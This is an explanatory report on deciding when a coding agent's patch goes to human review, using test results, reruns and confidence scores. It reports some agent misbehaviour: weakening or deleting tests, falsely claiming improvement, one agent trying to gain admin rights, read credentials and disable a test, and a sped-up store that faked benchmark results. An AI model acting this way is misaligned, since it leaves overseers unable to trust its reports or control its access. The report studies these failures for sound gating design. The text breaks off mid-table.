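# Using test failures, unstable reruns and other execution results to decide when an AI agent must stop for human review

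## Background: stopping an agent on the evidence of its own runs

A coding agent is an AI model that works on a programming task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run commands and read the results. Its runs produce evidence about the quality of its work, such as failed builds, passing tests, or repeated attempts that produce different results. A software team can use this evidence to decide which work proceeds automatically, which is dropped and which goes to a human reviewer. A rule that sorts work this way is called a gate. Escalation means stopping the agent and passing the decision to a person.

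### An upgrade with two failing tests

Suppose a company asks an agent to move one of its services to a new version of a library, a package of code that someone else maintains. The agent changes the version number in the project's configuration and rewrites the calls to the library that the new version no longer supports. The program then compiles without errors. Next the agent runs the project's 200 automated tests, each of which runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected one. Two tests fail. The agent now has a patch, a proposed set of changes to the code, and a gate must determine whether the agent continues working, reruns the tests or asks a person.

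Knowing that an agent has failed twice is little help in deciding whether to stop it, because the right response depends on the cause. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepBench, a benchmark of 203 real library upgrades that required repairs to the project's own code. In one upgrade, a new version of a client for the code-hosting service GitLab changed identifiers from ordinary integers to 64-bit ones. Two agents running GPT-5.5 updated part of the code but missed a helper function that converted the identifiers back, and tests that the agents had not seen exposed the mismatch. An agent should keep working after a failure like this, because the error message gives both the expected type and the actual one.

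Another DepBench task is to upgrade the query engine of a graph database. In the new version, adding one to the largest storable integer raises an error, but the project's old test expected a sum. The same two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old result, which was the wrong repair. A failing test can reflect a change in what the software should do, and a maintainer may have to choose between the old and new behavior. A third possibility is that the two failures are unrelated to the patch, because a test database did not start or a network call timed out. In that case, it makes sense to rerun the tests.

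Agents fail at upgrades of this difficulty more often than they succeed. Luo and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and agent software, and about 62 percent of the 2,030 runs failed. The best combination solved 100 of the 203 tasks, and all ten failed on the same 65. DepBench leaves out routine upgrades that need only a new version number, so the success rate over all upgrades is presumably higher. A clean build doesn't offer much reassurance either. *BreakGuard* (2026), a study of AI-written tests for library upgrades, uses 89 real Java upgrades that caused test failures rather than compiler errors. Even 200 passes out of 200 would leave some doubt. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 production services, according to Singer in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*. Luo and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the company reported an automated library upgrade that passed the existing safety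 checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

### The loop, the sandbox and a working gate

The agent in the example works in a loop. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) breaks each turn into an action, an observation, and a state that holds the record of the run so far and whatever the actions have changed. For a coding agent, the action is usually an edit or a command. The observation is execution feedback: output, compiler errors, crashes and test results. A failing test therefore guides the agent's next repair and is also evidence for the gate.

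The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as a layer of tools, memory, permission boundaries, validators and feedback channels. It includes a sandbox, an isolated place to run code. Isolation protects other systems from the agent and keeps outside influences from distorting the results of a run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends starting every run from a known snapshot of the code, limiting time, memory and disk, blocking network access unless the task needs it, and discarding the environment afterwards. Without these precautions, a file or process left over from one attempt can make the next attempt pass. Jarmak also separates failures of the environment from failures of the work. If the sandbox cannot start, the harness should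 hold back the patch, record an infrastructure error and try again without counting the episode for or against the agent.

Many software teams run their tests automatically on every proposed change, a practice known as continuous integration. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a harness that runs formatting, build and test checks just before that stage, when an agent has finished a patch. If any check fails, the harness shows the user an error and does not open a pull request, the formal request to merge a patch into the shared code. Spotify regards a missing pull request as a minor annoyance. It considers a pull request that fails continuous integration worse, because an engineer must decide whether to rescue half-broken code. The most serious case, in its view, is a patch that passes continuous integration but is functionally wrong.

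Spotify's gate prevents some failing pull requests by leaving no pull request at all, which is a better outcome, but tests alone cannot stop a wrong patch that passes them. The company therefore added a language model as a judge to compare the patch with the original request. Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated how accurate the vetoes were.

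### Why designers turn to execution results

Execution results take machine time, which is easier to spare than a reviewer's attention. DepBench limits its final checks to five minutes on 102 of its tasks and to between 15 and 70 minutes on the other 101. But Jarmak notes that in large organisations the full set of builds and tests can be too slow to run on every change.

Execution results also come from outside the model, since a compiler or test runner computes them from the code regardless of what the agent believes. Jarmak cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed to have improved its work in all 54 cycles, although 56 percent of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted every cycle, and the work fell 19 percent from its best state.

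Finally, a test run needs no access to the model's internals, whereas other ways of estimating confidence often do. One method uses the probability the model assigned to each fragment of text it produced, but Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models do not consistently provide these probabilities. Another is to have the agent attempt the whole task several times and compare the results, which multiplies the computation needed for a long run. A third is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes almost no extra computation, but Oh and colleagues consider the answers increasingly unreliable as a run grows longer and noisier.

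Since the agent reads the same feedback, a designer might let it decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works by planting twelve kinds of obstacle in otherwise solvable repair tasks. Some obstacles cleared on a retry. Others blocked testing but left a useful edit possible, so the agent should have saved its patch and reported it as unverified. The rest included barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no right to change. On those barriers, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help in 98.6 percent of runs, yet in 33.5 percent it continued until it reached its limit of 80 steps. Adding a tool for requesting human help cut that kind of overrun from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The overruns were thus partly due to the harness, though one of the models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely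 used the tool.

### Confidence, permission and harm

A confidence signal is any measurement that helps estimate how likely the agent's work is to be correct. The two failing tests and the agent's statement that it is 90 percent sure are both confidence signals.

Whether an agent is permitted to take an action is a separate question from whether its tests pass. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.5 Flash could not write to a protected folder, so it tried to gain administrator rights, tried to read protected credentials and disabled the failing test. A correct bug fix at the end would not have made these actions acceptable. Access rights and fixed prohibitions define what the agent may do, and a good test result should not loosen them.

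Two failing tests may indicate the same chance of error in a tool that formats internal reports and in code that charges customers' cards, but a mistake in the card-charging code would do far more harm. A sensible gate would send the card-charging patch to a person at a level of doubt that would be acceptable for the report formatter. The confidence signal covers only the likelihood of error, so the harm an error would do has to be assessed separately.

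### Measuring a confidence signal

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a signal gives 100 patches an 80 percent chance of being correct and 80 of them are, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error, one of the standard metrics in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gaps between that confidence and how often the predictions are correct, giving more weight to larger groups.

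A well-calibrated signal can still be useless. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of a signal that always predicts the overall success rate. A signal that gave every DepBench patch from the best configuration a 49 percent chance of success would be almost perfectly calibrated on that benchmark, but it would not show which patches to hold back.

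AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two correct patches score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch, and the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would change their calibration but not the AUROC, because their order would stay the same.

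On this measure, the alternatives to execution feedback have done rather poorly. When Oh and colleagues tried to predict whether customer-service agents would succeed from token probabilities and stated confidence, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. For a coding agent, *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.77 for a score that a much smaller model computes from the agent's output. A gate on that score reduced the error rate from 21 to 15 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks. The paper presents the score as a ranking of likely failures, not a calibrated probability. A ranking is enough to decide which patches a reviewer should see first, but not to promise an error rate.

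The automation rate is the share of cases that a gate lets through without human review, known as coverage in research on selective prediction. Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. A lenient gate lets 70 through, 14 of them wrong, for an automation rate of 70 percent and an error rate of 20 percent among the accepted patches. A stricter gate lets 50 through, four of them wrong, which lowers the automation rate to 50 percent and the error rate to 8 percent. But the reviewer then has 50 patches to read instead of 30, and 14 of those 50 are correct. An automation rate means little without the matching error rate, since a gate that accepts every patch has an automation rate of 100 percent.

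### Origins

These gates draw on older traditions in statistics and software engineering. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 with introducing the statistical idea of a classifier that may decline to answer. Chow's rule compares the penalty for a mistake with the penalty for declining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for declining: ambiguity, where several answers fit the case, and novelty, where the case is unlike the examples the classifier learned from. Later work on deferral also accounts for the error rate of the human expert who receives the case. The practice of blocking a merge when tests fail comes from software engineering. Spotify, for instance, runs compatibility tests whenever anyone proposes a change to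 its shared list of library versions, whether or not an agent is involved. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift in research on language models from scoring an answer after the fact to using uncertainty as a control while the model is still working. It describes simple threshold rules as easy to build but brittle.

### The argument for such gates

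The case for gating an agent on its execution feedback rests on four premises, which the following sections test.

1. **The evidence separates good work from bad.** Correct patches must produce visibly better results than incorrect ones. If they do not, the gate sends people something close to a random sample of the agent's work, and the patches it lets through are no safer than the rest.

2. **The agent does not shape the evidence.** The agent in the upgrade example could get rid of both failures by deleting two tests. This does happen: among 1,262 unsuccessful runs on DepBench, the AI models that Luo and colleagues used as annotators labelled 71 as cases where the agent had decisively weakened or bypassed a test.

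3. **A team can set a cut-off with known error rates.** Someone has to choose how many failures, or how much disagreement between attempts, should trigger a review, and has to know how many wrong patches will slip through at that setting. The figure must also hold for next month's tasks. Lin and colleagues found that pooling the measurements from all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late, so an error rate that looks fine on average may fail on long tasks.

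4. **The reviewer judges the case well enough to justify the cost.** Escalation helps only if the person catches errors that the gate could not resolve, and does so often enough to pay for the time and the delay. The reviewer also depends on what the agent hands over. In the requests for help that Chen and colleagues examined, agents almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7 percent of the requests only partly described how far the work had got and what the agent had verified.

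## What a failed build or test shows, and what a pass shows

How well execution feedback separates correct patches from incorrect ones depends on the check. A compiler error means the patch almost certainly does not work as it stands, while a clean build rules out very few kinds of mistake. Test results fall between these two, and a failure is usually more informative than a pass.

### What each kind of result rules out

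A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. In languages with declared types, it also checks that every function receives the kind of value it expects. If the agent in the library upgrade still calls a function that the new version has dropped, the compiler reports the missing name and there is no program to test. A successful build shows that names and types fit together, but a program that subtracts a discount twice will still compile. Python gives less assurance, because it normally looks up a name only when the program reaches it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch to the mathematics library SymPy that passed its tests even though it tried to catch an error type that the code had never defined.

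A crash shows that the program fails on at least one input or in at least one state of its environment. If the old version runs on the same input without crashing, the patch is the likely cause. The absence of a crash is only weak evidence that the program is correct, since most wrong answers come from programs that run to the end.

Timeouts are harder to interpret because an endless loop, a slow but correct algorithm and an overloaded machine all produce the same symptom. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for training coding agents, found that a project's own historical fix sometimes failed tests that set time and memory limits. It proposes checking that the program refuses an oversized request, or putting a bound on the amount of work it does, instead of timing it.

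Regression tests check that existing behavior still works. When one starts to fail, the patch has probably changed something the old code did, and someone has to ask whether the task called for that change, as it did in the graph-database upgrade from DepBench. Passing regression tests rule out damage to the behaviors they check, but they are no evidence that the agent has done what it was asked, since a patch that changes nothing also passes them all.

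A reproduction test fails while a reported bug is present and passes once it is fixed. If it still fails after the patch, the bug, as the test's author understood it, is still there. A pass is the most direct evidence that the patch achieved something, provided that the test failed on the old code. Teams don't always check this. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents wrote and projects accepted, and in 17 of 28 cases the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that even a sound reproduction test may capture only one example of the requirement. A patch can therefore handle that example and fail on similar ones.

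Sometimes no test checks the behavior a patch was meant to change. An audit called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks harder than SWE-bench Verified. The task was to let people register on a forum with only an invitation token and no email address, but both relevant tests supplied an email address. A coverage tool, which records the lines of code that a test run executes, can detect a patch that no test reaches, but it would not have helped much here, because a test can execute a changed line without checking what the line does. People also seem to notice such gaps more often than automated review does. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers identified inadequate testing of the requested feature as the main fault in 9.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while a pipeline of AI agents did so in 4.1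 percent. A gate should record "no relevant test" as a separate result, because recording a pass would make the untested patch look as safe as a tested one.

### Failures that the patch did not cause

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Ehsani and colleagues that found failing builds and tests to be among the main reasons projects reject agents' pull requests. But a missing package, a wrong database password or an unexpected version of Python can make a build fail regardless of what the agent wrote. The simplest way to tell whether the patch caused the failure is to run the same checks on the unmodified code in the same sandbox. If they fail there too, the patch is probably not the cause. Flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code, make a single comparison unreliable.

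A missing-package error can come from a badly prepared sandbox or from a real mistake by the agent, such as using a new package without listing it among the project's dependencies. The error message may be identical in both cases. The baseline run separates them, because the old code never needed the new package and so won't produce the error if the agent caused it.

The software that collects the results can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed 39 sources on patch testing, describe an early repair experiment on the PHP language that used the patched version of PHP to help judge its own test results. They recommend keeping the name and outcome of every test along with the logs. Otherwise, a run that skipped 50 of 200 tests, or whose output the harness could not parse, may look like one that passed them all.

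Finally, a test may require something that isn't in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5 percent of tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8 percent. One test file for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the agent had no way of knowing it should use. A correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error, which a gate could easily misclassify as a missing package.

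In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same fault on a larger scale in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. To show that a test was too strict, they had an agent write a different fix that followed the task description, then ran the test on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55 percent had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In their training sample, the share was 74 percent among tasks that a small model never solved and 20 percent among those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

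These rates probably overstate the problem for a working team. The benchmark tests are hidden, whereas an agent in a company can usually read the tests and see which names they expect. Still, the rates are a reason not to treat repeated failure as proof that the agent can't do the task.

### The arithmetic of a pass and a failure

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 patches, of which 300 are correct. The tests pass 95 percent of the correct patches and 20 percent of the wrong ones. So 285 correct patches pass and 15 fail, while 140 wrong patches pass and 560 fail. Of the 425 patches that pass, 285 are correct, which is 67 percent. Of the 575 that fail, only 15 are correct, or 2.6 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result directly:

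P(correct, given a pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.67

With these tests, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Before the tests run, the odds that a patch is correct are 3 to 7. A pass multiplies those odds by 4.75 (0.95/0.20), because correct patches pass 4.75 times as often as wrong ones. A failure divides them by 16 (0.80/0.05), because wrong patches fail 16 times as often as correct ones.

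The false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, strongly affects how much evidence a pass gives that a patch is correct. The table below shows the example at different false-pass rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Wrong patches that pass | Probability correct after a pass | Probability correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.3% |
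| 5% | 89% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 98% | 2.1% |

Cutting the false-pass rate from 20 to 5 percent reduces the number of wrong patches that pass from 140 to 35. It hardly changes the chance that a failed patch is correct, which depends much more on how often the tests reject correct work. If the tests passed only 70 percent of correct patches instead of 95, with the false-pass rate still at 20 percent, 14 percent of failed patches would be correct. A gate that dropped every failure would then discard 90 of the 300 correct patches.

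What a pass or failure shows also depends on how often the agent's patches are correct. Suppose that 80 percent are correct and the tests are as in the original example. A pass then raises the probability that a patch is correct to 95 percent, but a failure lowers it only to 20 percent, so one in five failing patches is correct. As agents improve, a growing share of failures will come from the tests and the environment, and discarding failed work without investigation will become more wasteful.

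Published audits rarely report the false-pass rate as defined here. They usually report the share of passing patches that are wrong. In the original example, that share is 33 percent (140 of 425), while the false-pass rate is 20 percent. A weaker agent would raise that share even if the tests stayed the same.

### Why correct-looking results are not enough

Testing a program requires knowing the right output. Researchers call the source of that knowledge an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. In an ordinary test, the author chooses certain cases and writes down the expected outputs. The specification, meaning everything the software is supposed to do, covers many more cases, and much of it may exist only in people's heads.

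*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, in case someone has configured it as a number. The original test tried only the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The test already ran the line with the error, so exposing it required a different input, such as a number, rather than running more lines of code.

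A test suite can look reliable simply because the same person chose both the tests and the errors used to check them. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) studied a suite that accepted code believed correct and rejected code believed broken, which is the usual standard. A reader who had not designed the suite's test cases then specified ten new faults, and the suite caught five. The programs were artificial and the faults simple, so the 50% catch rate is only an illustration.

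Tests based on the written requirements cannot catch some errors. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by recalculating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must save what its users send, and the test data did not resemble real data. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its stated requirements under stated conditions, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that no proof can show that the requirements express what people want or that the conditions match the world where the program will run.

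### Passing patches under stronger tests

Most of the evidence on false passes comes from SWE-bench Verified, which pairs 500 real issues from open-source Python projects with tests that the agent does not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* generously treats a patch as solving the issue if the reproduction tests pass, and as not having broken unrelated code if the regression tests pass. Several teams have since applied stronger checks to patches that passed both sets of tests.

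Wang and colleagues collected 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue, so they first ran every test file in the project. This exposed 68 patches, or 7.8 percent, that broke something else. One changed how Django encodes session data so that the existing decoder could not handle it.

The researchers then used a language model to write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the fix that the developers had merged. The model wrote such tests for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the clear cases, they estimated that 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. The true figure could be much higher because they could not classify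 so many of the patches they inspected.

Yu and colleagues re-examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They had a language model write tests for lines related to the fix that existing tests missed. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Two of the researchers analyzed 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

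The model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised that to 198, and then targeting plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. Most of the increase came from this second stage, which fits the password example.

The leading agent's scores also allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. Its patches passed the original tests on 394 of the 500 tasks, but the stronger tests rejected 83 of them. If the 106 patches that failed the original tests were all wrong, those tests accepted 83 of 189 wrong patches, or 44 percent. If some of the 106 were correct, the rate was higher. Even 44 percent is more than twice the rate assumed in the worked example, although human engineers had screened these tasks for quality.

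The problem persists with newer models. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 425 of the 500 tasks. Language-model auditors then searched for an input on which the reference patch passed a new test and the agent's patch failed it. They found one for 134 of the 425 passing patches (32 percent). The audit counted every such difference as an error, but some of the 134 patches may well be valid alternatives, since Wang and colleagues could not classify most of the differences they inspected.

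For SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter rule to 1,854 passing patches by a small model. They counted a patch as wrong only if two families of language models called it incorrect and a script then showed it breaking behavior that the original code and the reference patch shared. Under this rule, 26.1 percent of the patches counted as wrong and another 37.3 percent remained undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong without knowing the verdicts. One agreed in ten cases and the other in twelve, so the 26.1 percent probably includes some correct patches. But the rule also misses patches that fix only part of the problem and break nothing.

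### Passing patches in front of maintainers

A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into its code, can reject a patch for reasons that no test covers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often they would. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

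Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even after this correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

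Some of those rejections concerned verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were for false passes, where the maintainers found that the patch did not resolve the issue or broke other code. Minor objections do not seem to explain the gap, because the result was similar when METR counted as accepted every patch that a maintainer considered at least 80 percent of the way to acceptance.

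The agents faced harder conditions than in normal work, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The review was more lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

METR also checked a few patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, and maintainers considered the failure unjustified on only one of 27 issues. That rate is far below those in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model kept failing. The two results suggest that a failure is good evidence that a patch is faulty on an ordinary task, but much weaker evidence on a task that capable agents never seem to solve.

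### How far better checks close the gap

These findings may reflect weak tests, which teams can improve. The easiest improvement is to run the whole existing suite. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 7.8 percent of the patches counted as passing failed the full suite. Purpose-built tests can catch more. If the *SWE-ABS* suites removed the same share of passing patches in the worked example as they did in that paper, and every removed patch was wrong, the probability that a passing patch is correct would rise from 67 to 84 percent.

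Stronger tests can also reject good work. Before correction, 53 of the 500 strengthened suites depended on details of the reference patch. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious and kept a new test only if it passed with the reference patch and with every patch they had not labelled a false pass. Their tests caught only about a quarter of the known false passes.

It helps if whoever writes the tests works from the requirement instead of the patch. When the same model writes both, a single misreading of the task can produce a wrong patch and a test that accepts it. Datacurve built its DeepSWE benchmark around independent tests, which, according to Epoch AI, are hand-written and check observable behavior instead of a specific implementation. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's own comparison of DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, using 30 tasks from each.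 SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong work 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct work 24 percent of the time, against 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. DeepSWE's figures may be flattering, because Datacurve was assessing its own product with a language model as the judge. Lower error rates are plausible, though, because tests of observable behavior do not depend on function names.

In a property-based test, the author states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs to try to break it. For Django's session data, the rule could be that decoding an encoded session returns the original. This eases the oracle problem because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, though someone still has to think of the rule. The generator will also try values that the author would not have thought of.

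*SWE-Proof* gives an idea of how much rules can help, because it replaces sampled inputs with a proof that covers all inputs. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent a correct formal specification, its success rate on the benchmark's tests rose from 85.0 to an average of 95.1 percent. Almost all of those patches also passed verification, with a loss of only 0.9 percentage points. Part of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change. When the agent had to write the specification itself, its success rate did not improve. In a separate test, only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, most often because they covered only part of the required behavior. A property-based test built on an incomplete rule would also miss the behavior the rule leaves out, and it would check only a sample of inputs.

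Comparison with a reference program can reveal differences that nobody anticipated, but it leaves open whether the reference itself is correct. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, warns that if the expected answers come from the reference program itself, checking the program against them yields perfect agreement even if both are wrong. It recommends including some answers that a person has derived by hand.

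A bigger limitation is that most of the audits above relied on an existing correct patch, which a team fixing a new bug does not have. A library upgrade is a partial exception, because the team can send the same requests to the old and new versions of the service and compare the responses. Most differences will point to mistakes in the patch. Some, like the graph database's new overflow error, will be changes the library's developers intended, and the team cannot tell from the comparison alone which differences to accept.

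## Disagreement between repeated attempts, compared with the agent's stated confidence

A team fixing a new bug has no correct patch to compare the agent's work with, but it can run the agent several times and compare the attempts. If a task has one correct result and five attempts produce five different ones, at least four are wrong. If all five match, the agent is consistent, but it may have made the same mistake each time. The team could instead ask the agent how sure it is, which takes less computation. Comparing attempts has worked better so far, although most of the experiments used contest problems or factual questions, not patches to large projects.

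### Counting the attempts that agree

The agreement score is the share of attempts that give the most common result. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, defines it for k attempts at one task as

agreement score = (number of attempts that give the most common result) / k

If three of five attempts match, the score is 0.6.

Measuring disagreement between attempts requires a rule for when two results count as the same. A harness can compare short factual answers as text. Patches are harder to compare because two patches can have almost no lines in common and still behave identically. In the library upgrade from the opening example, the team could apply each of five patches to a fresh copy of the service, send every copy the same recorded requests, and group the patches whose responses match.

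Some differences between attempts are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings. The runs usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in different details, such as search phrases and date formats. Agents succeeded 90.2 percent of the time where the tool sequences were most alike, compared with 61.2 percent elsewhere. Differences in the details were not significantly related to success. The link between tool sequences and success is partly due to the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. Still, a gate that stopped the agent whenever the wording varied would block a lot of good work.

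Repeated attempts can also disagree because the request is vague. Yagubyan's agents varied more in the details they supplied when given a deliberately vague task, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings. More attempts won't show what the person wanted, so the agent should ask.

How much attempts differ also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each fragment of text. In a small test on 20 questions, Mehta set the temperature to zero, and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in every run, but a quarter of its answers were wrong. Its runs were still nearly identical at a higher temperature, until Mehta found that the service did not fully apply the temperature unless a second setting was also changed. Before a team relies on agreement, it should check that its attempts can differ.

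Each attempt also needs the kind of fresh sandbox that Jarmak recommends, because leftovers from one attempt could make later ones match it. Tests that give different results on the same code can instead make identical patches look different. The next section covers these tests.

### Weighing how far the attempts differ

The agreement score treats all disagreement alike. A program that differs from the others only on an empty list lowers the score as much as one whose output never matches theirs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) also measures how large the disagreement is.

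The researchers first ask a model for ten programs that solve the same task. They then use a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates varied inputs, to produce ten inputs, and run every program on all of them. They group together programs that give the same output or error on every input.

The distance between two groups is the average difference in their results over the ten inputs. For each input, the difference is 0 if both programs run normally and their outputs match, and 1 if the outputs don't match or only one program crashes. If both crash, the difference is 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error, since programs can fail with the same error for different reasons.

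A user normally receives one program, so the score measures how far the others are from that one. He and colleagues call it the top-ranked program. In their tests it was simply the first one the model produced. Its group serves as the reference point:

score = sum over all other groups of (share of programs in the group × distance from the top-ranked program's group)

A score of 0 means that all ten programs behaved alike, and higher scores mean more doubt. Suppose the top-ranked program's group holds 60 percent of the programs. Another group, with 30 percent, differs from it on one input in ten, and the last 10 percent differ from it on every input. If nothing crashes,

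score = 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.13

If the 30 percent group also differs on every input, the score rises to 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.40. The agreement score stays at 0.6, and entropy, a standard measure of how widely the programs spread over the groups, stays at about 1.3 bits.

In two of the real tasks, the ten programs split eight to two. One task was to replace every digit of a number with its largest digit. Eight programs were correct, and the other two crashed on negative numbers. The groups differed on one input in ten, for a score of 0.02. The other task was to simulate pouring water between a glass and a mug. Both groups were wrong and they disagreed on every input, for a score of 0.80. This score was higher partly because the top-ranked program was in the smaller group. If it had been in the larger one, the score would have been only 0.20, even though eight of the ten programs were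 wrong in the same way.

### Results on programming tasks

He and colleagues tested the score mainly on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming-contest problems. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.84 across four models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. Three earlier methods that also compare samples had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.74.

Contest problems suit this approach because most have exactly one correct output for each input. BigCodeBench has harder tasks, and many allow several valid outputs, so correct programs can produce different outputs for the same input. The researchers therefore grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfied, and AUROC was 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. That is probably the more realistic figure for a team working on an existing codebase.

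For Claude Opus 4.5, the score did no better than guessing on the easiest contest problems, with an AUROC of 0.48. The model solved 95 percent of these problems at the first attempt. If about a third of all the problems were easy, it failed only about 16 of them, so the estimate is very imprecise. It is still unclear whether the method helps when an agent already succeeds at nearly all of its routine work.

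For short programs, the extra computation is small. With GPT-4o-mini, three programs and three inputs took about two seconds per task and gave an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for ten programs and ten inputs. AUROC also depends on the choice of inputs. The fuzzer normally started from the benchmark's own test inputs, and without them AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

He and colleagues also used the score as a gate that accepts the top-ranked program if the score is at or below a threshold and abstains otherwise. They chose the threshold on one part of the LiveCodeBench tasks to make as many correct decisions as possible while accepting at most 5 percent of the wrong programs. On the remaining tasks, the gate accepted 6.4 percent of the wrong programs, slightly above the limit. Raising the limit to 20 percent changed little because the threshold with the most correct decisions was already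 strict.

Limiting the share of wrong programs that the gate accepts does not limit the error rate among accepted programs. GPT-4o-mini solved 49 percent of the problems on the first attempt, and the stricter gate was 74.5 percent accurate. If accuracy means the share of programs that the gate correctly accepts or rejects, the results for 1,000 tasks would be roughly as follows.

| | Accepted | Sent to a person |
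|---|---|---|
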